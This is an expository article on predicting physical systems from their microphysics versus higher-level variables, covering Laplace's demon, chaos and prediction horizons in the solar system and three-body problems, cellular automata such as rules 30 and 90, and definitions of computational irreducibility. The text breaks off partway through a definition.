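# Predicting a system's later state from its microphysics or from higher-level variables

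## Determination, prediction and explanation

Scientists can describe most physical systems, such as a gas, a living cell or a storm, at more than one level. They can list the position and speed of each part and apply the laws of motion, or they can look for laws that connect a few properties of the whole, such as temperature, pressure or density. Much of the argument over whether a complete physics of the parts would predict everything the higher-level sciences predict, and more, comes from treating several different questions as one. It is natural to expect that it would, since the parts make up the whole.

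### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the expectation its classic form in a popular essay of 1814, translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902). He imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of every body at one instant, and can analyze these data mathematically. One formula would then cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes".

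Laplace took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet, and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759, which was right to within weeks. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. But he wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had described.

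The passage appears in a book on probability because Laplace thought probability depends partly on what we know and partly on what we do not. Suppose that one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, the other two hold only white, and we are about to draw from C. The probability of drawing a black ball is one third. If we learn that A holds white balls, it rises to one half, and if we then learn the same of B, a black ball is certain, although the contents of C have not changed. Van Strien writes in *Was physics ever deterministic?* (2021) that the passage became well known only after the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond popularised it in an 1872 lecture.

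The first of the thought experiment's three demands is that the data be exact and complete. Laplace mentions forces and positions, but van Strien (2014), in *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics*, notes that he left out velocities, which the equations of mechanics also require. A rising ball and a falling ball can pass the same point under the same gravity and be in different places a second later. Exact data are infinitely precise, and complete data cover everything that could affect the system by the time being predicted. Light from a star can change what a person on Earth does, so a forecast of everything on Earth a month ahead needs the state of everything within a light-month of Earth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out.

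The laws must also be exact, cover every force that acts, and have equations with only one solution for each starting state. Laplace's contemporaries had a law of gravity good enough to predict the motion of comets, but no comparable law for the forces between atoms.

Finally, the intelligence needs unlimited power to calculate. In Laplace's earlier version of the idea, from a 1773 lecture, the intelligence simply grasps all the relations between things. The 1814 version adds that it subjects the data to mathematical analysis. This addition matters because whether the future follows from the present is a separate question from whether there is a procedure for finding it.

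Determinism is the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix the way things go thereafter, whether or not any intelligence can calculate it. *Determinism and Indeterminism* calls this condition "unique evolution", meaning that a given state always has the same history before and after it. For example, a frictionless pendulum started twice from the same position with the same velocity will swing the same way both times. Laplace's picture belongs to classical physics, whereas quantum mechanics, in its standard form, gives only probabilities for the results of measurements.

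### A box of gas

A sealed box of about four litres, at room temperature and ordinary pressure, holds roughly 10^23 gas molecules. The gas's microstate is the exact mechanical state of every molecule. Specifying it takes six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for momentum, which is mass times velocity (*Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). For this box, that is about 6 × 10^23 numbers. The macrostate describes the gas with a few variables that people can measure at their own scale, here pressure, volume and temperature.

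Each microstate has exactly one macrostate, so the pressure cannot change unless something about the molecules changes. But an enormous number of microstates share each macrostate. For example, swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules of the same kind changes the microstate but not the pressure or temperature.

A coarse-graining assigns each microstate to a macrostate and discards the remaining detail. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, treats it as sorting microstates into classes, where two microstates belong to the same class when every chosen macroscopic variable has the same value for both. He illustrates this with a system of four microstates, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Keeping only the first digit groups (0,0) with (0,1) and (1,0) with (1,1). Keeping only the second groups (0,0) with (1,0) and (0,1) with (1,1), and keeping both leaves all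 four distinct. The laws of motion do not determine which sorting is correct, and different questions about the same system may require different ones.

Macroscopic variables can have laws of their own. In a thin gas, pressure multiplied by volume is proportional to temperature, so halving the volume at constant temperature doubles the pressure. A person can make that prediction from three numbers without knowing that molecules exist.

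Reduction is the attempt to get such a law from a lower-level theory. The best-known definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, requires the laws of the higher-level science to follow logically from the theory of the lower-level one, usually with the help of statements that link the two vocabularies. For the gas, one such statement links temperature to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Other definitions require an explanation but leave open whether it has to be a derivation.

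### What "can it be reduced?" asks

Ask whether the behaviour of the gas reduces to the behaviour of its molecules, and the question could mean at least four things.

The question of whether microphysics predicts a system's later state could mean whether the microstate and the laws fix that state. In classical physics as Laplace conceived it, they do. The answer depends only on the laws, not on whether anyone measures the molecules.

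The question could also be whether anyone can get the data. At eight bytes per number, the microstate of the box would fill about five trillion one-terabyte drives, and no instrument could measure all those positions and momenta at once. Rounding the numbers does not always help, since small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems.

The question could also be whether anyone can do the calculation, given the data. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need a little over a day to move the whole gas forward one time step, even on the far too generous assumption that each molecule takes only one operation. Simulations of molecules commonly use steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so simulating one second of the gas would take about three trillion years.

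Finally, even if the computer finished and printed the new microstate, the result might not explain the gas's behavior. Its owner could find the pressure by adding up the impacts of molecules on the walls, but the printout might not show her why halving the volume doubles the pressure, in this box and in every other box of thin gas. McKenzie (2025) raises the same issue about whole sciences in *Emergence*, a review of how wholes come to have properties that their parts lack, asking whether we could explain all of biology if we fully understood chemistry.

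Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Prediction, for example, does not require determinism. If every collision in the box were slightly random, nobody could predict where a particular molecule would be in an hour, but the pressure would be as predictable as before.

### How a cellular automaton works

With a real gas, it is hard to tell which of these obstacles is limiting prediction. Some artificial systems, such as cellular automata, remove two of them, because people specify the laws and the starting state and so know both exactly. Zwirn (2023) recounts in *Explaining Emergence* that John von Neumann and Stanislas Ulam invented cellular automata in the 1940s. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each with one of a few possible values. At every time step, each cell takes a new value that depends, by one fixed rule, on its own present value and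 those of its neighbours.

The simplest interesting ones, the elementary cellular automata, consist of a single row of cells. Each cell is white (0) or black (1), and its next colour depends only on itself and the cells immediately to its left and right. Three cells can show eight patterns, so a rule is just a list of eight answers, one for each pattern. Each answer is 0 or 1, which makes 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who introduced these automata in 1983, numbered them by writing the patterns in a standard order, from 111 down to 000, and reading the eight answers as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

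| Left, centre, right now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell at the next step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of this binary place | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The ones are in the places worth 16, 8, 4 and 2, which add up to 30. If the left cell is white, the new cell is black whenever the centre or right cell is black. If the left cell is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are white.

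The first row is endless and white except for one black cell. All cells change together, so every new value comes from the old row. Far from the black cell, every pattern is 000 and the cells stay white. The white cell just left of the black one has the pattern 001 and turns black, the black cell has 010 and stays black, and the white cell just right of it has 100 and turns black. The next row is therefore 111 with white cells on either side.

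For the second row, five cells matter. From left to right they see 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. For the third row, seven cells see 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Stacked up, with the starting row at the top:

```
step 0    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 2    0 1 1 0 0 1 0
step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

MathWorld's *Rule 30* has the same rows and carries them much further.

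In the terms used for the gas, a complete row is a microstate and the rule plays the part of the laws of motion. The number of black cells in the row can serve as a macrostate, but it is a poor one for prediction. Steps 1 and 2 both have three black cells, while step 3 has six. The same count is therefore followed by three in one case and six in the other, so the count alone does not determine the next count.

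Some rules produce patterns that are much easier to predict. Rule 254, or 11111110, turns a cell black unless it and both its neighbours are white. From a single black cell it produces a solid black block that grows by one cell on each side at every step, so we can calculate that the block is 2,001 cells wide at step 1,000 without working out the 999 rows before it. No such shortcut is known for rule 30, and a system is called computationally irreducible if no shortcut exists.

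### How to measure the cost of a computation

Running rule 30 from a single black cell takes three cell updates for the first new row, five for the second, seven for the third and so on. The first n new rows take n² + 2n updates, which is 15 for three rows and 1,002,000 for a thousand. Doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the number of updates.

Computer scientists measure how much work a computation takes by counting basic steps, since seconds depend on the machine, and asking how fast the count grows as the problem gets bigger. Under the usual conventions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out, the size of a problem is the length of its written input, the count is for the worst input of that size, and constant factors are ignored. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³, bounds the count. It is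 exponential if the count multiplies by a fixed factor every time the size goes up by one, as 2^n does. When n is 10, n² is 100 and 2^n is 1,024, but when n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

Two procedures from arithmetic show the contrast. Euclid's method finds whether two numbers share a factor by dividing the larger by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. For numbers of 60 binary digits, this takes fewer than a hundred divisions. Finding the factors of one such number by trying every smaller number takes about 10^18 divisions, or some thirty years at a billion a second. Stopping at the square root cuts this to about a billion divisions, but the work still doubles with every two extra binary digits, so it grows exponentially.

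The work of computing rule 30 row by row is polynomial in the number of rows but exponential in the number of digits needed to write that number. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, for example, adds one digit but multiplies the work by about a hundred.

Polynomial growth does not make a calculation practical either. On the generous assumption of one operation per molecule per time step, the number of operations in the gas simulation is proportional to the number of molecules and to the number of time steps, so it is polynomial in both. Simulating one second of gas would still take three trillion years, because the gas contains 10^23 molecules.

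## Error growth in the solar system and the three-body problem

The solar system is a good test of Laplace's confidence because the difficulties that make the gas hopeless to predict are small there. It has eight planets instead of 10^23 molecules, and Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, counts their motion among the best modelled problems in physics. The computation has also become fast. In *Mean-element Parareal*, Hippke (2026) simulated the Sun and planets over five billion years in 52 minutes on 64 processor cores. Yet nobody can work out where the Earth will be on its orbit 100 million years from now, because any error in the planets' measured present positions, however small, keeps growing.

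### Poincaré and the three-body problem

Two bodies held together by gravity move on ellipses, which Newton showed how to calculate. Nobody found a comparable solution for three bodies. In 1885 King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway announced a mathematical competition. Its first problem asked for a series, a sum of infinitely many terms, that would give the position of every body in such a system. Henri Poincaré won with an essay that did not provide this series.

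*The simplest complexity* (Kol, 2025) describes how Poincaré simplified the three-body problem to a body too light to disturb the others, moving near a pair that circle each other. Some of these motions repeat exactly. Poincaré found that if the body starts slightly off a repeating path, each full period multiplies its deviation by fixed factors, some of them larger than one. If the factor is 2, a deviation of one metre grows to about a kilometre after ten periods.

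Poincaré also showed that the series astronomers were using for the planets generally diverge. Their terms shrink at first and then grow, so adding up only the early terms gives a good approximation for a long time but not forever. Laskar notes that Poincaré thought this harmless in practice, unless someone wanted to use the series to prove that the solar system is stable.

### How far ahead a measurement reaches

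Suppose that a planet's calculated position is wrong by a distance d at the start. In a chaotic system the error, while it is still small, grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. After a time t it is d × e^(t/T), where T, the Lyapunov time, is the time in which the error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches D, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d × e^(t/T) equal to D and taking natural logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

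t = T ln(D/d)

Laskar puts the Lyapunov time of the inner planets at about 5 million years. He also gives a rounder figure, that errors grow tenfold every 10 million years, which implies a Lyapunov time of 10/ln 10, or about 4.3 million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres after 100 million years. That is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so by then we can't calculate which side of the Sun the Earth is on.

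Better measurements help very little, because the initial error appears inside a logarithm. Measuring the Earth's position a thousand times better, to 1.5 centimetres, adds three tenfold steps, or 30 million years. If the growth rate stays the same, the horizon for an error of 150 million kilometres is:

| Initial error in the Earth's position | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 metres | 100 million years |
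| 1.5 centimetres | 130 million years |
| The width of an atom (10^-10 metres) | about 210 million years |
| The Planck length (1.6 × 10^-35 metres) | about 460 million years |

The Sun has about five billion years left before it becomes a red giant. Forecasting the Earth's position for that date would require an initial error of about 10^-489 metres, far below the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to break down. Accepting a final error ten times larger would extend the forecast by only 10 million years.

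The formula fails once the error is as large as the orbit, because the error can't grow any further. T can also be hard to measure. For the four giant planets on their own, *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) cites estimates of T between 7 and 20 million years, which varied with the time step used in the calculation. *Are numerical theories irreplaceable?* (2017) recounts Hayes's finding that the giant planets' motion may be chaotic or regular depending on where they start, and that both kinds of start fit the observations. In that case the measurements are too imprecise to show whether the formula applies.

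A computer also adds errors by rounding the numbers it stores. According to Hippke, two runs of the solar system that differ only in their rounding lose all resemblance within about 100 million years. So instead of comparing the planets' positions in his five-billion-year runs with those in a slower, conventional run, he checked that the two kinds of run conserved energy equally well, that the orbits turned at the same slow rates, and that Mercury's orbit became very elongated equally often.

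### Probabilities after the positions are lost

A planet's position on its orbit changes from day to day, while the shape and tilt of the orbit change over tens of thousands of years or more. In the 1770s Laplace and Lagrange isolated the slow changes by averaging over the planets' positions, and found that the planets' mean distances from the Sun do not drift. Laskar returned to this method in the 1980s with a computer. His averaged equations have 153,824 terms, but they describe only the slow changes in the orbits, so he could advance them 500 years at a time, whereas a conventional calculation that included Mercury needed steps of about half a day.

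This is a coarse-graining, because all the microstates in which the planets have the same orbits but different positions along them share one macrostate. The averaged equations also take about a thousandth of the computation. Hippke's method instead gains speed by cutting the time span into slices and computing many of them at once. It uses averaged orbits to guess where each slice begins, computes the slices in full and then corrects the joins. This gives the answer sooner but raises the total work from 5.8 core-hours to about 55.

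The averaged equations are still chaotic. Laskar found the 5-million-year Lyapunov time in them, so the shapes of the inner planets' orbits become unpredictable too. But averaging let him compute many futures from slightly different starts, and in 2008 he ran 1,000 of them over five billion years. In about 1%, Mercury's eccentricity (0 for a circle, approaching 1 as an ellipse lengthens) passed 0.6. Nobody could say which future was the real one, but over periods longer than 500 million years, the eccentricities and tilts of the inner planets' orbits spread out like random walks, and their distribution followed a simple law.

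The averaged equations become less accurate as two planets approach a collision, so Laskar and Gastineau (2009), in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, used the full equations, including the Moon and general relativity. They ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, all starting from states compatible with the observations. This took about six months on a French supercomputer, with one core per simulation. Mercury needs an eccentricity above 0.7 to hit Venus. It passed that value in 23 simulations (0.9%), in 20 of them more than three billion years from now. In the other 99%, the planets' orbits stayed much as they are today.

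In one run Mars's orbit became more elongated as well, and the orbits of the inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then computed 201 variations on that run. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus hit the Earth in 18, and Mars left the solar system in 5.

Shifting the starting positions by a few metres does not noticeably change these probabilities, but removing general relativity from the laws of motion raises the chance of a collision within five billion years from about 1% to about 60%. Laskar explains the difference with two slow variables, the orientations of Mercury's and Jupiter's elliptical orbits. Mercury's ellipse turns by 5.58 arcseconds a year and Jupiter's by 4.25. Without relativity, Mercury's rate would be 5.15, closer to Jupiter's, and the two planets would more easily enter a resonance that stretches Mercury's orbit.

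That explains why instability is rare in general, but not which initial conditions lead to it. A difference of a few centimetres in Mercury's initial position can determine whether the solar system stays stable for five billion years or Mercury is ejected. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) adds that no simple mechanism predicts which initial conditions lead to which outcome.

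### Passing stars and a dying Sun

Most such simulations treat the solar system as isolated, but Laplace's intelligence would also need data on stars that are now far away. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, simulated 1,000 futures of five billion years, each with its own random sequence of passing stars. They shifted each planet's starting position by at most 2 centimetres, far less than the real uncertainty. Five of the systems lost a planet, compared with one in a control set where the stars had a thousandth of their mass.

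Those numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. The control set also lost planets less often than the 0.8 to 1% expected from earlier simulations of an isolated solar system, possibly because of the coordinates the program used. So Kaib and Raymond ran two more sets of 1,000 futures. Each future included one encounter so strong that the solar system has only a 5% chance of one like it in the next five billion years. On average, 11.3% of these systems lost a planet. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.56% chance that a passing star destabilises the planets, which raises the total risk by 50 to 80%. A second program gave similar rates for a related set of strong encounters.

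Earlier studies had found Pluto completely stable over this period, but it was lost in 39 of the 1,000 simulated futures with ordinary passing stars. Kaib and Raymond estimate about a 0.2% chance that the Earth collides with another planet or leaves the solar system.

A single higher-level variable, the ratio of Neptune's orbital period to Uranus's, held much of the information about which systems would lose a planet. That ratio is now 1.96. Of the systems in which a passing star left it near 1.92, 3.8% lost a planet, compared with 58% of those left near 2.00, where the two planets' tugs on each other repeat in step with their orbits.

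The giant planets had seemed safe for much longer, with an estimated 10^18 years before their own chaos would dislodge Uranus. Batygin, Fuller and Adams (2026), in *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss*, study what happens when the Sun dies and sheds almost half its mass. In more than 60 test runs in which the gas left smoothly, the giant planets' orbits widened by a factor of about 1.85 and stayed stable. But newly formed white dwarfs, the remnants of such stars, seem to receive a kick of about 0.75 kilometres a second, which suggests that the gas leaves in lumps, each pushing the star a little.

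If the Sun sheds mass in lumps of a ten-thousandth of its own mass, it receives about 4,600 kicks in random directions, typically of 7 metres a second. In 19 of 48 simulations with lumps of this size, the giant planets were scattering violently or had already lost a planet before the white dwarf formed. About 90% of systems broke up within three billion years after that. With lumps less than a hundredth as large, 2% or fewer did. The forecast depends on the size of the lumps, which astronomers infer from the kicks and have not yet determined.

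### Triple systems and the Planck length

Chaos in the solar system is mild because one body is much heavier than the rest. Three bodies of similar mass at similar distances move more chaotically. They swing past one another until, almost always, one escapes and leaves the other two as a pair.

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, measured how accurate calculations of such systems need to be. They placed three equal masses at rest in 1,212 different triangles and let them fall together. Once one body had escaped, they ran the calculation backwards for the same length of time. Newton's equations work equally well in both directions, so an accurate calculation returns to its starting point. If it ends elsewhere, errors have grown too large to recover the initial positions.

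At about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, half of the systems failed to return. Boekholt and colleagues used a program that carries about 300 decimal places, and tightened the error tolerance, ε, step by step to 10^-70. The share that failed fell slowly, following

share ≈ 1.4 × ε^0.029

so each additional decimal digit of accuracy rescued only about 6% of the systems that were still failing.

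Boekholt and colleagues then applied the rule to three black holes, each a million times as heavy as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10^51 Planck lengths, and with ε at 10^-51 the rule gives 4.7%. They conclude that up to 5% of such triples need accuracy finer than the Planck length, and call these triples fundamentally unpredictable.

The number is well supported, since 10^-51 lies inside the range of accuracies they tested. But it holds for triples with no overall rotation, and they expect the exponent to differ for others. In Newton's mechanics positions are exact, so the starting state fixes which body escapes. The word "fundamentally" therefore assumes that nature does not fix positions more finely than the Planck length, or that something disturbs them at that scale. If so, the starting state would not determine the outcome in these triples, and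 more computing could not change that.

Some three-body systems start in regular regions of the possible starting states, where a tiny disturbance does not change how the system ends. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes a calculation that zoomed in until neighbouring starting states were 1/320 of a Planck length apart. Regular and chaotic regions still lay side by side at that scale.

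As with the planets, statistical predictions for three-body systems can be reliable even when individual predictions are not. Boekholt and colleagues compared the lifetime of each triple at the coarsest tolerance, 10^-6, with its lifetime at the finest. The same initial triangle could have very different lifetimes at the two tolerances, but a standard statistical test could not distinguish the two sets of lifetimes.

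Kol's theory predicts the statistics without following any individual system. It considers the space of all possible positions and velocities of the three bodies, and calculates how fast volume flows out through each exit, like gas leaking from a container. For bodies of 10, 15 and 20 solar masses, the theory gives the lightest a 78.4% chance of escaping, the middle one 15.9% and the heaviest 5.7%. Simulations gave the same three figures for systems that had gone through a chaotic phase. The theory is usually accurate to within about a percentage point, but that can be a large error for a rare outcome. With masses of 5, 15 and 25, it gives the middle body a 1.1% chance of escaping, compared with 2.6% in simulations.

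### What an exact formula can do

The three-body problem has an exact solution, contrary to common belief, so the lack of one does not explain all this. The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found it in 1909, as *Sur la solution de Sundman du probleme des trois corps* (2002) explains. His solution is a series that converges, unlike the ones Poincaré criticised, and it gives the positions of all three bodies at every time, provided the system has some overall rotation. In the 1990s Qiu-Dong Wang found series for larger numbers of bodies, according to *Majorant series for the N-body problem*.

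Sundman's method replaces time with a new variable that maps all past and future times to values between -1 and 1. As a result, ordinary moments end up extremely close to 1. Yeomans (1966), in *Exposition of Sundman's Regularization of the Three Body Problem*, reports a test by the astronomer Belorizky on a very easy case, in which the bodies stay at the corners of a rotating equilateral triangle and two of them each have 1/200 of the total mass. Belorizky wanted a position after about a sixth of a turn, to one decimal place.

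At that moment the new variable is 0.999..., with more than ten million nines. The series is a sum of rising powers of this number, which hardly shrink from one term to the next, so it needs more than 10^8,000,000 terms. With three equal masses it still needs more than 10^80,000. Yet in suitable units the coordinate Belorizky wanted is the cosine of the time. At time 1, the first three terms of the ordinary cosine series, 1 - 1/2 + 1/24, give 0.542, and the true value is 0.540. Yeomans calls Sundman's solution "quite useless" for computing positions, although it helped mathematicians understand what happens when two bodies collide.

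Here the starting data were perfect and the formula was exact, and the cost of using it ruined the prediction. A chaotic system can also have a formula that costs almost nothing. Take a number x between 0 and 1, and repeatedly replace it with

x' = 4x(1 - x)

Any such x can be written as sin²θ for some angle θ. Since 1 - sin²θ is cos²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ. The identity sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ turns this into sin²(2θ). Each step therefore just doubles the angle, and after n steps

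x_n = sin²(2^n θ)

To find the thousandth value, we can put n = 1,000 into the formula and skip the 999 values before it.

Doubling the angle also doubles any error in it. Starting from 0.3 and 0.300001, the tenth values are still close, at 0.0434 and 0.0430, but the twentieth are 0.942 and 0.033. The horizon formula applies with a Lyapunov time of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 steps, so measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by about ten steps.

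Writing the angle in binary shows where the information goes. Divide θ by π. Adding a whole number to the result does not change sin²θ, so only the digits after the point matter. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and the digit that crosses the point no longer counts:

```
start     0.0010110...
step 1    0.010110...
step 2    0.10110...
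step 3    0.0110...
```

Each step uses up one binary digit of our initial precision. Someone who has measured 50 binary digits can forecast fewer than 50 steps, and after that x could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The formula is exact for every n, but later values depend on digits that nobody measured. If the starting value is defined as exactly 0.3 rather than measured, we can calculate as many digits of θ as we need and easily find the thousandth value.

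The map is therefore chaotic but not computationally irreducible. When Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, its initial state is known exactly, but there is no known shortcut for computing its later states.

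## What computational irreducibility means

An astronomer can predict where a lone planet orbiting a star will be in a thousand years by putting the date into a formula, without simulating the orbits in between. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that such shortcuts are unusual and that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can find a later state with much less work than simulating every step.

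### Wolfram's argument

A prediction is a computation, and the computer performing it is also a physical system. Wolfram reasoned from this that a shortcut can work only if the computer performs more sophisticated computations than the system it is predicting. Some systems are universal, meaning they can imitate any computer if they start in a suitable state. Suppose a method always found a universal system's later state long before the system got there. The method has to run on some computer, and the universal system can imitate that computer running the method. To predict the outcome of this imitation, the method would have to finish long before it actually does, which is impossible.

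Imitating another system takes extra steps, so the argument rules out only shortcuts that save more steps than the imitation adds. It also rules out only methods that work from every starting state. For example, Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, another elementary cellular automaton, is universal, but if every cell starts white, the row predictably stays white forever.

Engineers could in principle build universal computers out of electric circuits, chemical reaction networks or hard spheres bouncing among obstacles. Wolfram admitted that these constructions are arcane, but he argued that ordinary systems are irreducible too, and that reducibility "may well be the exception rather than the rule". His evidence was that scientists study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts for them. This does not rule out shortcuts that no one has found.

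Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* proposed a principle that would close this gap, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It states that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of the same sophistication, and that no process exceeds that level. Wolfram extends it to processes with typical simple starting states, such as the single black cell of rule 30. If he is right, scientists' brains and computers are no more sophisticated than most of the systems they study, so they have no advantage that would let them predict those systems by a shortcut.

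The principle is an unproved conjecture. Researchers have found universal examples among many kinds of system, which gives it some support, but "obviously simple" has no exact definition to test the principle against. Wolfram found a class of systems that do not look simple but are reducible, though he strongly suspects that such systems are very rare.

A pattern can look complex and still be predictable without computing every step, as the powers of 3 show. In base 6 they are 1, 3, 13, 43, 213 and so on. To get each digit of a new row, take the digit above and to the right, halve it and round down, then add 3 if the digit directly above is odd. This rule is a cellular automaton with six colours, and Wolfram points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that its pattern looks complex. But we can compute row 1,000 with 14 multiplications, because squaring 3 repeatedly gives 3^2, 3^4, 3^8 and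 so on, and multiplying six of these powers together gives 3^1000.

### A shortcut for rule 90

In rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. The new value is left XOR right, which is 1 when the sum of the two neighbours is odd and 0 when it is even. From a single black cell, the first rows are:

```
step 0          1
step 1        1 0 1
step 2      1 0 0 0 1
step 3    1 0 1 0 1 0 1
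step 4  1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

If we added the two neighbours without reducing the sum to odd or even, each cell's value would be the number of routes to it from the starting cell, moving one place left or right at every step. A route that ends x places to the right after t steps must go right k = (t + x)/2 times and left t - k times. There are C(t, k) such routes, where C(t, k) is the binomial coefficient, so the cell is black exactly when C(t, k) is odd. If t + x is odd, no route reaches the cell and it is white.

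For t = 1,000,000, C(t, k) can have about 300,000 digits, but we only need to know whether it is odd. C(t, k) is the number in front of y^k when we multiply out (1 + y)^t. The square of 1 + y is 1 + 2y + y². The middle term is even, so for this purpose we can drop it and write 1 + y². Squaring again gives 1 + y⁴, then 1 + y⁸, and so on. For t = 5, which is 4 + 1, we get

(1 + y)^5 = (1 + y)^4 × (1 + y) → (1 + y⁴)(1 + y) = 1 + y + y⁴ + y⁵

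so C(5, k) is odd when k is 0, 1, 4 or 5. The actual coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, which agrees. In general, the surviving values of k are those we can make by adding up some of the powers of 2 that make up t. In binary, this means that wherever k has a 1, t must have a 1 too.

Take row 1,000,000 and the cells 48,576 and 48,574 places to the right of the centre. For the nearer one k is 524,287, and for the farther one it is 524,288:

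```
t = 1,000,000    11110100001001000000
k =   524,288    10000000000000000000
k =   524,287    01111111111111111111
```

The only 1 in the binary form of 524,288 is under a 1 in t, so the cell at offset 48,576 is black. The last binary digit of 524,287 is a 1 under a 0, so the cell at offset 48,574 is white. Each answer takes at most 20 digit comparisons, while running rule 90 for a million steps takes about 10^12 cell updates. Wolfram Science's *Pascal's triangle and rule 90* gives the number of black cells in row t as 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of t. A million has seven 1s in binary, so only 128 of the row's 2,000,001 cells are black.

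Nobody knows a formula like this for rule 30. If the left, centre and right cells are p, q and r, the new cell in rule 30 is black when p + q + r + qr is odd. Without the product qr this would be rule 150, which, as Wolfram notes, mathematicians can analyse completely with ordinary algebra. With the product, the effects of separate black cells no longer add up, so the method used for rule 90 fails, though this doesn't rule out other methods.

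Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, sort the elementary automata by comparing the work of running them with the work of writing row n directly. Ignoring constant factors, and starting from one black cell, their comparison includes these cases:

| Rule | Pattern | Running n steps | Writing row n directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The black cell stays where it is | n | constant |
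| 2 | The black cell moves one place left at each step | n | n |
| 90 | Nested triangles | n² | n |
| 30 and 110 | Irregular | n² | unknown |

### Why the informal definition fails

Wolfram's informal statement is that we cannot learn a system's state after n steps without going through almost as many steps ourselves. This has to be a claim about a single program that gives the right answer for every n. Taken literally, it is false of every system, because a program written for one particular n can store the state and print it. For example, row 1,000 of rule 30 has 2,001 cells, so a program that stores them can print them in about 2,001 steps, whereas running the rule takes 1,002,000 updates.

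We can also make any such program faster by a constant factor. Two steps of rule 30 depend on five cells, so we can replace its table of 8 entries with a table of 32 and take two steps at a time. Taking ten steps at a time needs a table of 2,097,152 entries. Wolfram recognises this and answers that the more complicated rule may not save any real effort. We can avoid the difficulty by ignoring constant factors, as computer scientists usually do, and comparing only growth rates.

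The growth rate depends in turn on the machine. Zwirn and Delahaye use Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions and can compute anything an ordinary computer can. A one-tape machine checks whether a word reads the same backwards in time proportional to the square of the word's length, because it has to keep running from one end to the other. A two-tape machine takes time proportional to the length. Extra tapes can at best reduce n² to n, but that difference is as large as the one between running rule 90 and writing its row directly, so a definition of irreducibility must specify the kind of machine. Zwirn and Delahaye's two-tape machine runs rule 30 in about n² steps, while their one-tape machine needs about n³.

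Finally, a program can avoid writing rows 1 to n - 1 of rule 30 without taking a shortcut to row n. Swapping black and white everywhere turns rule 30 into rule 135, so the program could run rule 135 from a single white cell on a black row and swap the colours back at the end. It would do the same work on a colour-reversed copy of the pattern.

### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Zwirn and Delahaye repair the definition by specifying which paths count as nearly the same. Their definition covers any function f from whole numbers to whole numbers. For example, f(n) could be row n of rule 30 read as a binary number. Rows 1, 2 and 3 are 111, 11001 and 1101111 in binary, so f(1) = 7, f(2) = 25 and f(3) = 111.

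One definition of computational irreducibility starts with machines that, given n, must write out f(1) through f(n) in order. For rule 30, this amounts to running the automaton. Such an enumerating machine is efficient if no other is faster by more than a constant factor. An efficient one for rule 30 takes about n² steps, because it has to write the first n rows, which contain about n² cells.

They then add machines that go through nearly the same steps. A machine is an approximation of an enumerating machine if it writes intermediate results r1, r2 and so on up to rn, in order, and one fixed helper program can quickly turn each of them into the corresponding value of f. The program that runs rule 135 is an example, because its intermediate results are the rows with the colours swapped, and the helper swaps them back.

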